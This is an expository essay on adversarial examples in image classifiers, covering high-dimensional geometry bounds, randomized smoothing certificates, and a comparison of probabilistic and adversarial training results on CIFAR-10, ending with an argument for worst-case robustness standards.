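Suppose each input has 3,072 values, like a CIFAR-10 photograph, and each value is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network fails on everything beyond a straight boundary at distance t from the centre. This cloud of inputs looks the same from every direction, so we can rotate the axes until the boundary is x₁ = t. Then

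violation rate = Pr(x₁ > t) = 1 − Φ(t)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below t. For t = 3.09, the violation rate is 0.1%.

Now let an attacker move each input by a straight-line distance of up to ε. The best move heads directly for the boundary, and it succeeds whenever x₁ is above t − ε:

robust error = 1 − Φ(t − ε)

With ε = 3.09, this is 1 − Φ(0) = 50%. With twice that distance, it is 99.9%.

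A move of 3.09 is small here, at 5.6% of the typical length of an input measured from the centre, which is √3072 ≈ 55.4. If inputs had only two values, their typical length would be about 1.4, and the same move would be more than twice that. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, the move would be 0.8% of the typical length.

A random move of the same length spreads over all 3,072 directions and typically changes x₁ by only about 0.06, which raises the failure rate from 0.100% to 0.102%.

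Making failures rarer only slowly increases the distance that the attacker needs. If the network failed on one input in a billion, the boundary would be at 6.0 instead of 3.09, so a millionfold drop in the violation rate would less than double that distance.

A cleverly curved boundary wouldn't help either. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, states that a straight boundary leaves the fewest inputs within reach of the failing region. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, give it in a form that applies to any network with violation rate μ on such inputs:

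robust error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.001) = −3.09. The 50% above is therefore the best possible result for a defender with this violation rate.

The direction of the boundary does matter if the budget limits the change to each value separately. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 values, changing each by 0.056 moves the input by 3.09. If it depends on only one value, the attacker has to change that value by the full 3.09.

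### Theorems about whole populations

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for the same effect in trained networks. They invented a task in which each input is a point, given by 500 values, on one of two spheres. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on.

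A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random points. But a gradient search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points there, while the two closest points among 10,000 random ones were 1.25 apart.

"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of values in each input. For n = 500 and an error rate of one in ten million, that is 0.23. In tests of 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, the distances were close to this limit whenever errors were common enough to measure.

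The limit disappears if the network makes no errors. One of the designs, a simple network that squares its weighted sums, reached a perfect solution with unlimited training data. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect solution and trained it on a million examples, a search could find errors after 1,000 training steps. The average loss kept falling during this training, while the worst-case loss rose.

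*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every "concentrated" population, meaning one in which any set holding at least half of the probability lies close to nearly all the inputs. The proof expands the failing set twice. The first expansion brings at least half of the population within reach, and the second brings in nearly all the rest.

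Their result also covers inputs made of n independent bits, where the number of flips the attacker needs grows only with √n. For example, if a network takes 10,000 fair random bits and fails when at least 5,155 of them are 1, about 0.1% of inputs fail. An attacker who can flip up to 155 bits, or 1.55% of the input, can make about half of all inputs fail.

Both of these results need a network that makes some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped that requirement. Their inputs have values between 0 and 1, so they fill a cube with n dimensions. They assume that the network assigns at most half of the cube to a class, and that the class is nowhere more than U times as dense as an even spread. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

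1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The paper has 2π in the exponent, but its preceding inequality gives π.) For an evenly spread class, U = 1, and a move of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of inputs. For comparison, the cube's diagonal in 3,072 dimensions is 55.4.

This theorem counts every change of label, including changes that are correct because the moved point belongs to another class. It is also weak for the usual per-pixel budget. With U = 1 and a budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

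### Natural images don't fit the assumptions

All of these theorems assume that inputs are spread widely, but natural images fill only a tiny part of the cube because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. U can therefore be enormous.

Shafahi and colleagues show how much this matters by enlarging handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. This adds values, but U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect, and they prove that the limit on robustness stays the same once distances are scaled to the larger image. Classifiers with ordinary training did become easier to fool as the digits grew, which they attribute to the training. They also found CIFAR-10 photographs far easier to attack than digits of 56 × 56 pixels, though both have about 3,100 values, so the number of values can't fully explain the difference.

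Digits also show that, on real data, the failing share only loosely determines how far away the failures are. Gilmer and colleagues drew a straight boundary across the direction in which digits vary most. It cut off 1% of the digits, and the average distance to the failing side was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. When they drew a boundary across a direction in which digits barely vary, it cut off 0.01% of the digits, a hundred times less than the first boundary, but the average distance was 0.084, nearly 80 times shorter.

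Other researchers have tried to measure the limit for real photographs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method and showed a large gap between the best networks and the theoretical limit. Prescott and colleagues improved the estimate and found that, for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, concentration would still allow an imperfect classifier to be more than 93% robust. The best networks in the comparison below are less than 50% robust. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main reason image classifiers are so easy to attack.

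Their estimate of the limit may be too high, because they look for any failing region that stays small when expanded, and nobody knows how to train a network that fails only there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also requires the failing images to have uncertain labels, which is more realistic because real classifiers tend to make errors on such images. This requirement lowers the estimated limit in every setting tested.

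*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a theorem in the opposite direction, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked this by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. The volume that a class occupied fell exponentially as the number of values per image rose, so higher-resolution images are further from the conditions that make attacks inevitable. Yet attacks became easier as resolution rose, on every kind of network tested. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly larger changes than forcing any wrong label, and this gap also narrowed at higher resolutions.

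So nobody has derived the weakness of image classifiers from geometry alone. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this weakness comes from the data or from the design of the networks. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain it by itself.

### Noise around one photograph

The Gaussian assumption does hold when researchers create the noise themselves. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, took single photographs and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. If a share μ of the noisy copies fail and the boundary is straight, the nearest error lies at a distance of

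−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

from the clean photograph. For σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions, more than 20 times as much. To double the distance to 0.46, the failure rate under noise would have to fall from 1% to about one in 600,000.

Real networks don't have straight boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that a gradient search could find. The predicted and found distances were close for most test images in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). In one ImageNet example, adding noise with a length of about 31 to a picture of a panda made the network label it a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The nearest such error should be at a distance of 0.246 according to the formula, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at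 0.024, so the prediction for a single class can greatly overstate the distance to an image's nearest error.

By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the network and even if its boundary isn't straight. This proof doesn't cover the clean photograph, which is at the centre of the noisy copies and isn't typical of them, so the evidence for clean images is only experimental.

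The link between failures under noise and vulnerability to attack also has exceptions. A digit classifier trained on attacked images resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but did no better under noise. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on attacked images departed furthest from the straight-line prediction, with errors further away than the formula suggests. A failure rate under noise therefore can't replace a search for attacks, but it is a useful warning. Several published defences that had turned out not to stop attacks didn't help against noise either.

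### Randomized smoothing: a worst-case guarantee from samples

The same geometry can also help the defender. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from the original network f. To label an input, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times and chooses the label that f gives most often to the noisy copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for this method.

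Suppose there are two classes, and f gives the right label to a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is above 1/2. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the noisy copies shift with it. Points far in the direction of the move become more likely, and points on the opposite side become less likely. The change in likelihood depends only on a point's position along that direction.

The worst case for the defender is therefore that all the failing points lie as far along that direction as possible, beyond a straight boundary. For their share to be 1 − p, the boundary has to be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move it is closer by r, and the share of correct votes is

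Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other arrangement of the failing points removes fewer votes, so no move shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change g's label.

Nobody knows p exactly, but sampling gives a lower bound. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the right label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, because 0.99993¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8, the guaranteed radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. A million correct copies would raise the radius only to about 4.35σ. If p were 90%, the radius could never exceed 1.28σ, however many samples we drew. More noise gives a larger radius, but only if the network can still classify the noisier images.

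The guarantee covers only g. The original network f could fail on many points inside the radius, or even on x itself, as long as failures are rare among the noisy copies. Anyone who wants the protection has to deploy g, which runs the network many times on each input.

As with any proof of local robustness, the certified label can be wrong, and *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to certify neighbourhoods of misclassified points. Each certificate also relies on a random sample, so it can fail by chance. At 99.9% confidence, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be expected to fail.

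Smoothing works for networks of any design. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify that 49% of ImageNet test images remain correctly classified under every change shorter than 0.5, at a time when no other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet. A change of length 0.5 can shift one colour value by half its full range, or all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph by only a third of a step each on the usual 255-step scale.

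Gaussian noise protects only round neighbourhoods like this one. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to protect neighbourhoods of other shapes with other kinds of noise, and negative results that limit the method.

### Training against most changes instead of all

Smoothing needs a network that classifies noisy images well, and developers can train for that directly. The usual defence is adversarial training, or training on attacked images. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, consider this too conservative because it lowers accuracy to handle a few extreme changes. They aim for robustness to most changes rather than all. Their method draws random changes to each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss.

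The fullest comparison is *PRBench*, in which Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models. The table sets the newer methods beside the ordinary, noise-trained and attack-trained CIFAR-10 networks already described, all of one design called ResNet-18. The failure rates under noise count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, while the rate under attack counts all test images:

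| Training | Accuracy | Fails under noise of 0.03 | Fails under noise of 0.08 | Fails under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 2.36% | 23.81% | 100% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0.88% | 9.08% | 100% |
| Worst random changes (Robey and colleagues) | 89.91% | 1.33% | 12.25% | 100% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 0.37% | 2.11% | 53.66% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 83.34% | 0.45% | 2.26% | 51.01% |
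| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 0.32% | 1.87% | 55.99% |

PGD training uses the gradient search described earlier, and TRADES also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. AT-PR runs several searches for each image and trains on the failing point surrounded by the largest neighbourhood in which every point fails.

The PGD row shows most clearly that a low failure rate under random noise gives little protection against an attacker who searches. The attack can make this network misclassify about 45% of the images it normally gets right. Random noise within the same budget makes the network fail 0.37% of the time, roughly 120 times less often.

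Measured accuracy also depends on the attack. The network trained with the method of Robey and colleagues had an accuracy of 33.45% under a plain gradient attack and zero under a stronger one. Robey and colleagues report that their method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in *PRBench* it took 61 seconds per pass through the data, against 30 for adversarial training with PGD.

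From these results, Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves performance under noise "for free", and they cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for training aimed at noise. This is a change of direction for one of them, Xingyu Zhao, whose guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) had called for such training.

The claim depends on leaving out the images that a network gets wrong without noise. If we multiply accuracy by the success rate under noise of 0.03, the network trained on random noise is right on 93.3% of noisy images and the PGD network on 83.5%. (This ignores wrong answers that noise happens to correct.) At 0.08, the figures are 85.6% and 82.1%, respectively. The adversarially trained PGD network does better only under stronger noise, such as 0.1, where it is right on 81.0% of images and the noise-trained network on 77.5%. For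 a camera with mild sensor noise and no attacker, training on noise is the better choice.

The newest method gives up some resistance to attack for better results under noise. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, create attacked images with noisy gradient steps and then give less weight to the most extreme ones. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 use larger noise and a different attack, so they don't line up exactly with *PRBench*:

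| Training | Accuracy | Fails under noise of 0.1 | Fails under noise of 0.2 | Fails under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 50.18% | 83.64% | 100% |
| Adversarial, single-step search | 87.16% | 11.12% | 40.09% | 99.95% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.00% | 4.74% | 22.97% | 55.06% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 80.33% | 4.75% | 21.78% | 60.77% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.44% | 4.47% | 19.38% | 69.49% |

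Compared with PGD, the new method lowers the failure rate by 0.27 percentage points at a noise level of 0.1 and by 3.6 points at 0.2, but raises it by 14 points under attack. The network trained with a single-step search has less than a quarter of the ordinary network's failure rate at a noise level of 0.1, but is just as defenceless against an attacker.

All the attack figures in both tables are minimums.

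### Which standard security needs

Supporters of the probabilistic standard consider worst-case guarantees needlessly strict because they expect some isolated failures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares adversarial training with worst-case methods in complexity theory and robust control, which are also often too conservative.

In *PRBench*, PGD training roughly tripled the error rate on unaltered images. Accepting that many more errors for the sake of safety makes little sense if nobody is attempting the attacks that the training is meant to stop.

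The case for the strict standard is that attackers do not sample inputs at random. Ford and colleagues argue that errors on randomly corrupted images already show that a system isn't secure. That is too strong as a general rule, because their own digit classifier resisted small attacks without improving under noise. But inferring security from rare failures is much worse. In high dimensions, a failing region can be tiny and still lie within a short distance of half the input population, so calling such failures "isolated" is misleading.

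An attacker who can't search can still succeed by trying many times. If the attacker adds random noise to a fresh image on each attempt against the PGD network, which has a failure rate of 0.37%, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 187 attempts and reaches 97.5% after 1,000. A low failure rate is therefore evidence of security only if attackers get few attempts and can't learn from them.

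For a system under attack, then, I would side with the strict standard, provided its budget covers the changes an attacker would really make.
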